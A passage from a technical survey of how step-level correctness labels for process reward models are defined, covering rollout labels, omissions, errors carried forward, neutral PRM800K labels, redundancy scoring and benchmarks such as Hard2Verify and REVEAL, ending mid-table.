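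Their correction uses another language model to check whether each successful continuation succeeded by revising the step. If so, the success no longer counts as evidence for that step. In the worked case, all six recoveries involve correcting the false identity, so the count drops from 6 of 8 to 0 of 8 and the hard label changes to 0. In effect, this restores the words "without undoing it" from the rule that Uesato and colleagues gave their annotators. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, accuracy rose for every completer, to between 67% and 69%, but about three labels in ten still disagree with the human ones.

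Some of the remaining label errors are on correct steps from which the completer failed to reach the right answer. Reading the failed completions doesn't help much, because a later mistake is no evidence about the earlier step. Xie and colleagues address these errors by training a PRM in rounds. Wherever its score differs from the label by more than a set amount, the score replaces the label in the next round. This risks overwriting good labels when the PRM is confidently wrong. Judging by ProcessBench, the method helped more than it harmed, as average F1 rose from 30.4 with the original rollout labels to 44.3 after the correction for revised steps, and to 57.4 after the training in rounds.

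In one of their published examples of this kind of error, a solution factors 10101 into 3, 7 and 481 and treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. The PRM trained on plain rollout labels gave this step 88.9 out of 100, and the final version gave it 35.8.

Xie and colleagues describe all these discrepancies as noise, because they hold that a step's correctness should not depend on the model that continues from it. If correctness is the construct, they are right about the variation, but "noise" suggests random error, and much of this error is systematic. Drawing more than eight samples reduces the random error but not the error that arises when a strong model repairs false steps. Zhang and colleagues put the point better when they say that rollouts train a value model, which predicts future success. For predicting whether this particular model will finish the problem, a score of 0.75 is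 more useful than the label "erroneous".

### Errors of omission

Completeness errors pose a problem that even careful human annotators can't entirely avoid, because something missing has no line of its own. Suppose a problem asks for the sum of all real solutions of √(x + 6) = x, and a model writes three steps:

0. Squaring both sides gives x + 6 = x².
1. Hence (x − 3)(x + 2) = 0, so x is 3 or −2.
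2. The sum of the solutions is 3 + (−2) = 1.

The value −2 does not solve the original equation, because √4 is 2, not −2. The correct sum is 3. The solution doesn't check the two candidates or note that x can't be negative.

One annotator could mark step 0, where the condition x ≥ 0 should have appeared. Another could mark step 1, which produces the candidates and should have tested them. A third could mark step 2, the first step that relies on the missing check. All three would agree about what went wrong but return different indices. ProcessBench's criteria include missing conditions and justifications but do not specify which step should carry the label. Its annotators also had a tutorial, which may have set a convention.

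The other rules more clearly place the first error in step 2. Steps 0 and 1 are true, since any solution of the original equation must be 3 or −2, and a solver can reach the right answer without undoing them. Under Uesato and colleagues' rule, the first major mistake is therefore in step 2. Rollouts would probably give the same label, because a competent model that starts after step 1 can still test −2 and discard it.

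Another reason to mark the step that relies on the missing check is that a PRM scores step 1 using only the text up to that point, when the check might still follow. An annotator who has read the whole solution knows that it never does. If the annotator marks step 1, the PRM has to predict the omission, while a critic model can see it in the full solution. Labels placed where the justification should have been could therefore make PRMs look worse than critic models for reasons that have little to do with judging mathematics. ProcessBench doesn't record error types, so nobody can count how many of its labels this affects.

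An omission can also leave the final answer correct. If the same problem asked for the largest solution, the three-step approach would correctly end with 3. Comparing final answers would not reveal the missing check, and whether the omission still "affects validity" depends on how much rigour the annotator expects.

Uesato and colleagues report a case in which an annotator marked an empty line as a solution's first error. The solution adds up the sea creatures that two people caught and works out every number it needs, so the empty line before the final answer is only a gap in the layout. The researchers would have called the solution correct.

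### Labels from planning problems

In some domains, a program can determine whether a step is allowed and whether it helps. In *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, Pisano and Navigli (2026) built step labels this way from problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language, a formal language for describing a starting state, a goal, and the actions that lead from one state to another. Each action has explicit preconditions. Each problem becomes a reasoning task, and each action, translated into ordinary English, becomes a step.

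At every state, the program draws random actions, some of them illegal, and labels each one. It then takes the best action and repeats the process from the next state until it reaches the goal. A planning program that guarantees shortest solutions supplies the best action and helps sort the others into five categories.

| Category | Definition | Reward | Illustration from Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes |
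|---|---|---|---|
| Non-executable | The action's preconditions do not hold. | 0 | walking into a wall |
| Dead end | The goal is no longer reachable. | 0.25 | pushing a box into a corner away from its target |
| Backtracking | The best plan from the new state returns to an earlier state. | 0.5 | stepping away from the box and having to step back |
| Suboptimal | The action is valid but belongs to no optimal plan. | 0.75 | starting along a longer route |
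| Optimal | The action belongs to at least one optimal plan. | 1 | starting along the shortest route |

The middle categories resemble the second condition in Uesato and colleagues' rule, that the solution can still succeed without going back. Here, the planner checks this by exact search, so the label doesn't depend on a completer's ability or on luck. The scheme also separates illegal steps from unhelpful ones, which human annotators sometimes label neutral. If the cosine steps were planning actions, the false identity would be non-executable, with a reward of 0, and the true but roundabout formula would be suboptimal, with a reward of 0.75. The soft rollout labels ranked these two steps in the opposite order.

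The method also needs only ordinary processors, and it produced 984,974 labelled steps from 14,714 problems in eleven domains. However, only the categories are precise, not the rewards assigned to them. The planner's output gives no reason to reward backtracking exactly twice as much as a dead end, and someone who cares only about correctness might give every legal action the same score.

However, the program can only label errors that the formal language can express, which excludes misreading a word problem or recalling a formula wrongly. There is also no equivalent of an omission like the unchecked −2, because the program tests every precondition itself and an action can't be executed if one fails. Each step translates a single action, so the steps are less varied than model-written paragraphs, and each wrong step follows a sequence of optimal ones. Pisano and Navigli also left out problems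 with very long plans, mainly because they expected PRMs to have trouble learning from them. The average optimal plan has about eight actions.

Even so, what a PRM learns from these labels seems to carry over to other tasks. When Pisano and Navigli added the planning data to PRM800K and Math-Shepherd, the resulting PRMs improved on mathematical benchmarks and especially on non-mathematical ones. The human and rollout labels still supplied all the examples of mathematical mistakes in those mixtures.

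## Steps that follow an error, and errors that are later corrected

In the cosine problem, the step after the first error states that cos(−28°) = cos 28°. This is true, but −28° only came up because of the false identity in the previous step. The last step, n = 28, follows from the earlier steps but is false. If steps are labeled by whether they are true, the cos(−28°) step is right and the last step is wrong. If they are labeled by whether they follow from the earlier steps, both are right. If they are labeled by whether the argument so far is sound, both are wrong.

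Zheng and colleagues say they ended ProcessBench's labels at the first error because it is hard to judge whether the steps after an error are correct. In their example, a step calculates x = 2 when x should be 3. The later steps can be valid algebra and still use the wrong number.

### One solution under several rules

Other researchers do label the later steps, but they use different rules. A solution published by Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, is useful for comparing the rules because it contains a mistake, steps that build on it, and a correction. The problem gives the distances and times of five runners and asks who had the second highest average speed. The answer is Briana, who ran 4 units of distance in 2.5 units of time, a speed of 1.6. The solution has eleven steps, numbered from 1:

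- Steps 1 to 4 set up the problem correctly.
- Step 5 gives Briana's speed as 0.625.
- Step 6 works out the other speeds, ranks the runners using 0.625, and puts Carla second.
- Step 7 repeats this ranking.
- Step 8 checks Briana's speed by dividing 2.5 by 4, which is upside down, and gets 0.625 again.
- Step 9 notices the mistake, recalculates the speed as 1.6 and puts Briana second.
- Steps 10 and 11 confirm the ranking and give the right answer.

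*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of competition mathematics, has the strictest rule for inherited mistakes. Its annotators were told to mark a step wrong if it relies on an earlier mistake, even if the step is otherwise correct. If a solution claims that 1 + 1 = 3 and then adds 5 to get 8, both steps are labeled wrong. Many teachers instead use "error carried forward" grading, in which a student who makes a mistake in one part but uses the result properly in the next still earns marks for that later part.

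*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025), a study of logic puzzles, labels inherited mistakes separately. It splits each step into a premise and a conclusion, and calls a false premise a "cascading error" if it comes from an earlier conclusion. Cascading errors made up 17–20% of the premise errors in reasoning by five open models. These shares are rough, because the analysis covered only 50 chains of reasoning and an automatic labeller built on GPT-4o agreed with human annotators 71% of the time.

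*AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about sound recordings, uses an intermediate rule. It labels a step correct if the step only restates earlier reasoning, even after an error, but wrong if the step uses the error to reach a further conclusion. The wrong step gets the same error type as the original mistake. For example, if a model falsely reports a dog's bark and later picks an answer because of it, both steps are labelled as errors about what the recording contains.

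Lee, Hong and Lee (2026) needed a label for every step in ProcessBench, so in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* they treated every step after the first error as wrong. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) gets the same pattern by labelling prefixes instead of steps. A prefix is the solution up to and including step t, labelled 1 if it contains an error and 0 otherwise, so the label can change from 0 to 1 but never back. Every prefix label is well defined, but after the first error the labels no longer show whether the current step is itself correct.

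| Rule | Erroneous steps in the runners' solution | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Label only up to the first error | 5 (no verdict on 6–11) | 1 |
| Count only new mistakes | 5, 8 | 2 |
| Mark new and inherited mistakes separately | 5, 8 new; 6, 7 inherited | 2 + 2 |
| Excuse steps that only restate | 5, 6, 8 and perhaps 7 | 3 or 4 |
| Count every step that rests on a mistake | 5–8 | 4 |
| Count everything after the first error | 5–11 | 7 |

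Labels that separate new mistakes from inherited ones are the most useful to publish, because anyone can convert them into most other kinds of label. They can't be recovered from a label that gives only the first wrong step. The label "5", for example, doesn't show that step 8 contains a new mistake or that step 9 is sound.

The last rule gives the oddest result because it marks the correction in step 9 as an error. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may not match real reasoning. They used the labels to estimate how often a PRM scores a correct step above an incorrect one. The estimate was 0.759 for a PRM trained on rollout labels and 0.765 for one trained with their method. This difference is small enough that a few mislabelled later steps could change which PRM ranks higher.

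### The case for the first error

All six rules agree that step 5 is wrong. This is the best argument for the first-error convention: annotators who would disagree about steps 6 to 11 can still agree on one well-defined target. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, use the convention for this reason, and their account of standard PRM training shows what it leaves out. If a PRM gives step t a probability rₜ of being correct, and the first error is at step j, training maximises

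log p(j) = log(1 − rⱼ) + Σₜ﹤ⱼ log rₜ.

With the example scores for the cosine solution (0.98, 0.96, 0.31, 0.40 and 0.35), the PRM gives the correct label a probability of 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.69, or about 0.65. The calculation does not use the last two scores. The PRM's training loss and ProcessBench result would be the same whether it gave the statement cos(−28°) = cos 28° a score of 0.95 or 0.05.

Hard2Verify's published percentages imply that 158 of its 200 solutions contain an error. Annotators marked 780 steps as wrong in total, so about 80% of the wrong steps come after the first error in their solution, and a first-error label would miss them. The labels do not show how many of these later steps are new mistakes.

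The missing labels often matter little when the user chooses among solutions by the product of their step scores, since one low score makes the whole product low. Later scores matter more if the solution corrects the error, or if the user ranks solutions by the score of the last step, as Yang and colleagues do. They also matter in training if each step is rewarded separately. *MPBench* (2025), a benchmark for reasoning about text and images, tests PRMs on finding the first error and on finding all errors, and describes the second task as crucial for fine-grained training rewards.

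Scores for labelling every step and for locating the first error are not directly comparable. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which covers models that use tools, the strongest model labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but located the first error only 65.8% of the time. The paper suggests that the errors that follow from a mistake make its source harder to identify. Some of the gap would exist anyway. If a nine-step solution goes wrong at step 4 and stays wrong, a model that marks errors only from step 5 onward labels eight of the nine steps correctly but gets no credit for locating the first error. The two measures still ranked models similarly, with an average correlation of 0.90.

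### Hard2Verify

Pandit and colleagues took 80 problems from recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions and divided them into steps. After removing unsuitable responses, such as those with a few long, dense steps, the researchers had 200 solutions with 1,860 steps. Of these solutions, 78.5% answer open-ended questions, so a verifier can't simply check the final answer.

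The 52 annotators, 35 of whom had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, worked with the official solutions and could also use software and language models. Each solution went through one round of annotation and three of review. On average, a solution took 90 minutes to grade and 63 to review. The strict rule suits this material, because a competition proof must be correct throughout to get full marks.

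The instructions also cover omissions, which ProcessBench's written criteria don't assign to a particular step. If a proof as a whole misses a case, the annotator marks its last step. If the missing case belongs to an intermediate result, the annotator marks the step that states this result, and any steps that depend on it are wrong too.

Each score below is the harmonic mean of accuracy on correct items and accuracy on erroneous items, the same formula as ProcessBench F1. The items are steps in the first column and whole solutions in the second, where the model gets credit for an erroneous solution only if it identifies the exact first error.

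| Model | Every step | First error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B (open model from OpenAI) | 74.6 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 39.3 |
| UniversalPRM-7B | 60.3 | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 37.3 |

Weak verifiers mostly failed by accepting nearly every step. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B accepted 89.5% of the correct steps but flagged only 22.1% of the wrong ones. Part of the reason may be that a PRM trained only on steps up to the first error has not been trained to reject a valid step built on a mistake. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same PRM's first-error score, which doesn't depend on how annotators treat later steps, is also much lower on Hard2Verify (37.3) than on ProcessBench (78.3). Harder problems and subtler mistakes are more likely causes of that drop.

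The choice of task also affects which PRM scores higher. UniversalPRM-7B scores far above the Qwen PRM on all steps but well below it on first errors, so the high correlation in *AgentProcessBench* does not guarantee that any two PRMs will rank in the same order on both tasks.

The wording of the question also affects scores. When Pandit and colleagues asked for a verdict on every step and took the first "no" as the answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro's first-error score rose from 52.5 to 62.8 and GPT-5's from 69.7 to 75.7, but the score of Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, fell from 45.2 to 33.6. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) found that a ProcessBench-optimised prompt that tells the model to be as critical as possible did not improve Qwen3-8B in thinking mode on Hard2Verify.

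In *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 scored 85.3 on all steps with the original prompt, about the same as GPT-5. With a new prompt to list defects and the steps they affect, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 73.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 71.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.5 and the open model GLM-5.2 69.4. The combined verdicts of three copies of gpt-oss-120B scored higher than the Claude and Gemini models, by up to 12 points.

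Gemini 3.1 Pro scored surprisingly far below what Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored with the original prompt. The treatment of inherited errors may be part of the reason. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the judge finds a false claim in step 3 and notes that the rest of the case depends on it, but lists only step 3 as defective. Under Hard2Verify's rule, the steps that depend on the claim are also wrong, so a judge that reports only the source of an error misses them. As one would expect from this, 81.7% of the steps Opus 4.6 flagged were wrong, but it flagged only 62.5% of the wrong steps. Wang and colleagues interpret the lower figure as missed defects. They compared the two prompts only on GPT-5.4, whose score fell by just 1.4 points, so it is unclear how much the new prompt lowered the other models' scores.

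Running a verifier several times can catch more of the errors. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey et al., 2026) ran GPT-5.4 mini eight times on each solution and counted a step as wrong if any run flagged it. This caught around 90% of the erroneous steps, whether the model read the original proof or a version rewritten into self-contained modules. It also produced more false alarms, because an extra run can only add flags.

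### Mistakes that the solution repairs

The solutions in Hard2Verify are finished proofs. A reasoning model's working is messier, because the model may try an approach, check it and start again. On AIME 2024 competition problems, the long solutions that Yang and colleagues studied averaged 25.8 steps and contained about 12 words each that signal second thoughts, such as "reconsider". Under a first-error label, the runners' solution fails at step 5, although its last three steps are sound.

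Yang and colleagues tested existing PRMs on two sets of solutions with correct final answers, one with no errors and one with errors that the model later corrected. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 98% of the first set and 88% of the second, Skywork-PRM-7B accepted 93% and 59%, and Math-Shepherd's PRM accepted 79% and 27%. Rejecting a corrected solution is a mistake if the construct is whether the final answer can be trusted, but not if it is whether the solution contains a false step.

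Yang and colleagues propose two labelling rules for such solutions. Under "error propagation", a step that builds on a mistake is labelled wrong. Under "error cessation", a step that corrects the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach is labelled correct. In the runners' solution, this makes steps 5 to 8 wrong and steps 9 to 11 correct. A language model applied the rules, and accuracy depended heavily on which model was used. When people checked both the verdicts and the reasons for them, OpenAI's o1 was right on 96.3% of steps and GPT-4o on 66.8%.

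They trained a PRM with 7 billion parameters on 1.7 million samples labelled this way. When it chose among 64 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, it picked one with the right answer 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the best of the other PRMs and 71.2% for one trained on PRM800K. It also had the highest F1 on individual steps, 0.828 compared with 0.768 for the next best. The step result is weaker evidence, since the test labels came from o1 and human annotators who had been trained on the same two rules.

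These PRMs differ in much more than their treatment of later steps. A narrower experiment used the same kind of data throughout and changed only which labels the PRM was trained on.

| Training labels | MATH, best of 64 | AIME 2024, best of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the first error | 78.0% | 20.0% |
| Up to the first error, with extra solutions to equalise the number of labels | 79.2% | 16.7% |
| All steps | 79.2% | 23.3% |

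Labelling every step helped a little when the training solutions were the same. When the number of labels was held equal instead, the advantage on MATH disappeared, and the PRM trained on first errors was slightly ahead at 16 and 32 candidates. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the three results there are six, five and seven correct answers. Labels on later steps seem useful mainly because they provide more training data per solution. The experiment doesn't show that a label after an error improves a PRM more than a label before it.

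Rollout labels are also less reliable for longer solutions. Yang and colleagues labelled 1,000 solutions using two different completers, which gave the same hard label to only 79% of steps. Agreement fell as solutions got longer.

How much the first-error rule loses in practice depends on how often models correct their mistakes. *First Try Matters* (2025) suggests that reflection corrects fewer mistakes than it appears to. The paper defines reflection as everything in a chain after the first candidate answer. Training on chains with more reflection improved accuracy by making the first answer right more often, not by teaching the model to correct wrong answers. This definition excludes mistakes that the model corrects in the middle of a calculation, before it has proposed any answer.

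## Redundant, unhelpful and unverifiable steps

A step that only confirms an answer adds no mistake to a solution but doesn't advance it either. Such steps are hard to label as simply "correct" or "erroneous". There are four cases to distinguish. The first three examples below come from a problem about finding the area of a rectangle that has a perimeter of 36 and is twice as long as it is wide.

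- A true but repeated step: "The length is twice the width, as stated."
- A true detour: "A diagonal would cut the rectangle into two equal triangles."
- A plan or remark with no truth value: "Let me turn the words into equations first."
- A factual claim that the available evidence cannot settle: "A school uses about 50,000 litres of water a week", when the annotator has only a general article about schools.

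Repetitions and detours are true, and a plan can be sensible or foolish but not false. The claim about water, however, may well be false, and the annotator has no way to check it.

### The meaning of 0 in PRM800K

PRM800K's annotators labeled each step −1 (negative), 0 (neutral) or 1 (positive). Lightman and colleagues describe the neutral label differently in the main text and the appendix. In the main text it indicates ambiguity, and a step may get it for being subtly misleading or for being a poor but technically valid suggestion. In the appendix, a neutral step is correct, reasonable, appropriate in context and easy to verify. A positive step meets the same conditions and also makes progress, and every other step is negative. A 0 therefore means that a step is correct but makes no progress under the appendix's definition, though it can also mean that the step is hard to judge under the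 main text's.

The annotators' instructions call the three labels Great, Okay and Bad, and their definitions are closer to the appendix's. Okay is for steps that repeat, stall or only offer encouragement. In one example, the problem is to find the last digit of 2^10000. Writing out 2¹ = 2, 2² = 4 and so on is Great at first, because it helps to reveal the pattern in the last digits. If the writer still hasn't noticed the pattern, further lines become Okay at some point between 2⁶ and 2¹⁰. The instructions leave that point to the annotator's judgment and don't require annotators to be fully systematic about such cases, so some disagreement between Okay (0) and Great (1) is to be expected even among careful annotators.

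A true step can still be labeled Bad (−1) if a reader would need pencil and paper to check it, if it goes in circles, or if it leads into an obvious dead end. An approach that eventually fails can be labeled Great if a smart person might reasonably have tried it, because the model should learn to recover from failed attempts.

OpenAI published one annotated solution as a guide to the data. The problem asks for the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The first two steps state the aim and propose factoring both numbers, and both are rated 0. According to a comment, the first is not incorrect but makes no progress. The third step factors 200,000 as 2⁵ · 10⁴, which equals 320,000, and is rated −1. The annotator then rated four alternatives to the third step. One repeats the false factorisation and is rated −1. The other three are rated 0, including one that only proposes using a factor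 tree. None of the seven steps is rated 1, although five contain no error.

### How the treatment of 0 changes the error rate

Most PRMs give a single score per step, so their developers must decide how to treat steps labeled neutral (0). Lightman and colleagues introduced the neutral label partly to postpone this decision until test time. They usually count neutral steps as correct, but they also tried counting them as negative. This lowered the accuracy of their PRM's selections from 78.2% to 77.4% when step scores were multiplied, and raised it from 77.6% to 77.8% when the minimum step score was used instead. The larger difference is four problems out of 500, so the choice hardly affected best-of-N selection. One possible reason is that all the candidates came from the same model and contained similar numbers of neutral steps.

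*Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (Pala, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) instead splits the label into three. Its model, PathFinder-PRM, learns three yes-or-no labels for each step: whether it is free of mathematical errors, whether it is consistent with the problem and the earlier steps, and whether it is "correct", which here means that it is free of errors and also contributes optimally to the solution. A PRM800K label of 1 becomes (1, 1, 1), and a 0 becomes (1, 1, 0). A −1 doesn't show which kind of error occurred, so a language model fills in the three labels, and the researchers discard any −1 step that it labels (1, 1, 1).

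This conversion relies on the appendix definition of neutral. If some annotators used 0 for steps they found misleading or couldn't judge, PathFinder-PRM learns to treat those steps as error-free. A benchmark could avoid that assumption by leaving neutral steps out of its score.

Here is a full solution to the rectangle problem, with PRM800K-style labels. The correct area is 72.

| Step | Content | Label |
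|---|---|---|
| 1 | Let me turn the words into equations first. | 0 |
| 2 | Call the width w, so the length is 2w. | 1 |
| 3 | The perimeter is 2(w + 2w) = 6w. | 1 |
| 4 | Therefore 6w = 36. | 1 |
| 5 | Dividing by 6 gives w = 6. | 1 |
| 6 | The length is twice the width, as stated. | 0 |
| 7 | The length is therefore 12. | 1 |
| 8 | A diagonal would cut the rectangle into two equal triangles. | 0 |
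| 9 | The area is length times width, or 12 × 6. | 1 |
| 10 | The answer is 74. | −1 |

The solution contains one mistake, but the share of rejected steps ranges from 10% to 40%.

| Treatment of 0 | Rejected steps | Share rejected | First rejected step | Accuracy of a PRM that accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10 | 1 of 10 (10%) | 10 | 90% |
| Not optimal (PathFinder-PRM's third label) | 1, 6, 8, 10 | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 | 60% |
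| Left out | 10 | 1 of 7 (14%) | 10 | 86% |

The change in the first rejected step matters most for a benchmark like ProcessBench. A PRM that had learned PathFinder-PRM's third label perfectly would reject the opening remark, and a tester who took that step as the PRM's answer would mark the answer wrong. PathFinder-PRM's other two labels avoid this problem because they reject only step 10.

Keeping the labels separate doesn't guarantee that a PRM gets better at recognising redundancy. PathFinder-PRM first predicts the two kinds of error, then predicts the reward in a second pass. Pala and colleagues report that using two passes raised its overall PRMBench score from 64.9 to 67.7 but lowered its non-redundancy score from 57.9 to 52.1.

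### Separate scores for validity and redundancy

*Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024) introduced ReasonEval, which keeps error and redundancy apart in the score itself. A valid step contains no mistake in calculation or logic. A redundant step is valid but does not help to solve the problem. For each step i, the evaluator estimates the probability that the step is positive, neutral or negative, and computes

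validity: Vᵢ = p(positive) + p(neutral)

redundancy: Rᵢ = p(neutral)

(V here has nothing to do with the chance of success that rollouts estimate.) A whole solution gets the lowest validity and the highest redundancy of any of its steps:

V = min(V₁, …, V_N), R = max(R₁, …, R_N)

Suppose the evaluator gives the repetition in step 6 probabilities of 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05. Its validity is then 0.95 and its redundancy 0.85. The false answer in step 10, with probabilities of 0.06, 0.04 and 0.90, has a validity of 0.10 and a redundancy of 0.04. If no other step has lower validity or higher redundancy, the solution scores 0.10 for validity and 0.85 for redundancy. These scores indicate that it probably contains both an error and a repetition.

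The paper describes redundancy as a step's lack of utility given that the step is valid, but the formula gives the probability that a step is both valid and redundant. The conditional version would divide p(neutral) by p(positive) + p(neutral), which gives 0.40 for step 10 instead of 0.04. The two versions are nearly equal for steps that are almost certainly valid.

Using the minimum step score makes sense for validity, because one false step can ruin a solution. The maximum step score is a poor measure of how much redundancy a solution contains, since one superfluous remark in a 100-step solution can give the same score as 50. The maximum also tends to be higher for longer solutions. If each step independently had a 5% chance of a high redundancy score, 40% of ten-step solutions would contain at least one such step, compared with 87% of forty-step solutions.

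*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) uses ReasonEval-7B to assess IGPO, a training method that shortens a model's reasoning. IGPO's solutions had lower redundancy than those from AttnPO, a competing method, on six mathematical benchmarks, and higher validity on most of them. Shorter solutions have fewer steps, and so fewer chances to include a very redundant or very doubtful one, so some of the advantage could come from length alone. Averaging the scores over steps, or reporting the share of tokens in redundant steps, would help separate the effect of length from that of step quality.

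### Claims that the evidence cannot settle

Readers can usually check a step in a mathematical solution from the problem and the earlier steps, but they can't check a claim about the world this way. *VersaPRM* (2025), which trains a PRM for several domains, uses a labelling prompt with the grades GOOD, OK and BAD. Correct but redundant steps are OK, while steps that take extensive effort to verify, for example because they need an obscure reference, are BAD. The rule for BAD is reasonable when the writer should have spelled out a calculation, but in history or medicine it would also give the worst grade to true facts that are hard to look up.

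The REVEAL benchmark, introduced in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024), has a more careful rule. It contains 1,002 answers from three language models to 704 questions that require outside knowledge and several reasoning steps. Annotators first decided whether each step was relevant to the question. They then classified it as an attribution step, which introduces a fact that needs an outside source; a logical step, which draws a conclusion from earlier steps; or both.

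The annotators compared each attribution step with up to three Wikipedia paragraphs and labelled it fully attributable, partially attributable, contradictory or unsupported. "Unsupported" means that the paragraphs neither back nor contradict the claim. Annotators labelled logical steps correct or incorrect, assuming that all the stated facts were true. In one example, a model gives Texas 39.53 million people and California 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has the larger population. The conclusion is false because the Texas figure is wrong, but the logical step is correct because the conclusion follows from the two figures.

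Of the attribution steps, 43.8% were fully attributable and 38.6% were unsupported. Jacovi and colleagues checked 40 of the unsupported steps themselves and found that 19 were false and 21 were true.

| Reason why a true step was unsupported | Steps |
|---|---|
| The paragraphs were relevant, but the check needed further knowledge or reasoning | 13 |
| The paragraphs were irrelevant | 6 |
| The paragraphs supported only one of two claims in the step | 1 |
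| The search did not identify which person "Brown" referred to | 1 |

Forty steps are too few for a precise estimate, but a benchmark that relabeled "unsupported" steps as "erroneous" would clearly mislabel many true steps, and one that relabeled them as "correct" would hide about as many false ones. The label also depends on the search for evidence, since a better search could change it even if the answer stayed the same. Jacovi and colleagues therefore limit the label to whether the paragraphs supplied with the step can support it.

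REVEAL keeps undecided cases in a separate set, REVEAL-Open. Five annotators labelled each step, and if no label for attribution or logic had the support of at least three of them, the researchers moved the whole answer to this set. REVEAL-Open contains 224 answers, 18% of the total, and the main set contains the other 1,002. On attribution steps, annotators disagreed most often about how much general knowledge to bring to the paragraphs (about 26%), followed by the definitions of the labels (about 24%). On logical steps, they disagreed most often about calculations and units (42%).

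Leaving these answers out of the main benchmark makes its labels more reliable but also removes some of the hardest cases. A verifier's score on the main set is therefore weak evidence of how the verifier would handle an ambiguous answer. The researchers released all five annotators' labels, so others can apply a different cut-off.

The dataset is less useful for studying irrelevant steps, because 98.6% of its steps are relevant and its rules don't treat an answer as incorrect for containing an irrelevant one. All the language models that Jacovi and colleagues tested on relevance performed at the level of a baseline that labels every step relevant.

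### Neutral steps in tool use

A model that searches the web or operates a program often can't know in advance whether an action will help. *AgentProcessBench* labels 8,509 steps from 1,000 attempts at such tasks by their effectiveness:

| Label | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct, and clearly advances the task | reading a tool's output correctly, or fixing an earlier mistake |
| 0 | Reasonable, with little or no effect on progress | opening a valid web address that returns an error, or restating a plan |
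| −1 | Incorrect or harmful | inventing evidence, breaking a policy, or repeating a failed action without a real change of strategy |

The neutral label is meant to keep models from losing credit for necessary trial and error, but it also groups very different steps together. Opening a dead link and restating a plan both get a 0, even though the first is a reasonable way to look for information and the second only takes up space. Anyone training a model to search freely but write concisely would have to separate these steps.

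Neutral steps are fairly rare in the benchmark, but counting them as errors can raise its error rates considerably. In successful attempts at BFCL, a set of tool-use tasks, 3.8% of steps are incorrect and 4.3% are neutral, so the error rate would more than double, to 8.1%. In failed attempts at GAIA, which requires research on the web, it would rise from 62.6% to 72.8%. The relative increase is larger for successful attempts because they contain few incorrect steps.

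The language models tested as judges in the benchmark had trouble distinguishing neutral steps from errors and tended to give positive labels. A weak model can also have a relatively high share of correct steps. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 did, despite completing the fewest tasks of the five models that supplied the attempts, because it tended to give up early on hard tasks.

### Whether to discourage redundant steps

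The reasons for treating redundancy as an error, as PRMBench does, are mostly practical. Every unnecessary step uses tokens, which take time and computing power to generate, and rewarding each step separately can encourage padding.

The main objection to penalising redundant steps is that one often can't tell a useful check from a redundant one until it is over. Suppose a model's calculations are wrong one time in ten and a second calculation always reveals the mistake. Nine of every ten checks will only confirm the original result. A rule that penalised all nine would teach the model to stop checking, and it would then miss the mistake in the tenth case. Failed searches and abandoned approaches can be useful in the same way. Both sides can be right, because the objection is about how a label affects training, not whether the step is true. A benchmark can accommodate both by recording redundancy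 separately, as ReasonEval does, and letting whoever trains the model decide whether to penalise it.

RECAP, the training method of Zhou and colleagues, shows what one such policy does in practice. Its annotating model sorts the dependencies between steps into three kinds. A "support" link means that the later step requires the earlier one, a "context" link means that the earlier step is helpful but dispensable, and a "restate" link means that the later step only repeats the earlier one. The final answer starts with a responsibility of 1 and passes it back along the links. If step j depends on several earlier steps, step i receives from it

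(γᵢⱼ / Wⱼ) × resp(j),

where γᵢⱼ is the weight of the link and Wⱼ is the sum of the weights of all links into j. Support links have the largest weight, context links a smaller one, and restate links a weight of zero. In the rectangle solution, step 9 needs the width from step 5 and the length from step 7. If both are support links, each gets half of step 9's responsibility. Nothing needs the diagonal in step 8, so it gets none.

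The result depends on which steps the annotating model links. If it linked the length in step 7 to the repetition in step 6 instead of the original statement in step 2, the repetition would receive credit. None of that credit would pass back to step 2, because a restate link has a weight of zero.

Responsibility doesn't show whether a step leads towards the right answer, since a false step can support everything after it. RECAP therefore also measures how much each step raises or lowers the probability that the policy gives to the known correct answer. It combines the two into a weight w, scaled to average about 1 over a solution's tokens. If A is the training signal for the whole solution, positive for a better-than-average attempt and negative for a worse one, the signal for a step is

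[(1 − β) + βw] × A.

Zhou and colleagues used β = 0.3 when comparing the method's components. With that setting, a step with no responsibility still gets 70% of A, so RECAP does not treat redundancy as an error. A repeated step still gets a reward in a successful solution and a penalty in a failed one, but both are smaller than those for the steps the answer depended on.

The researchers compared RECAP with GRPO, which gives every token of a solution the same signal, and with two methods that penalise length. The more elaborate of the two, LEASH, adjusts its penalty to reach a target length.

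| Model | Training | MATH accuracy | Tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GRPO | 72.2% | 641 | 24.2% | 1,529 |
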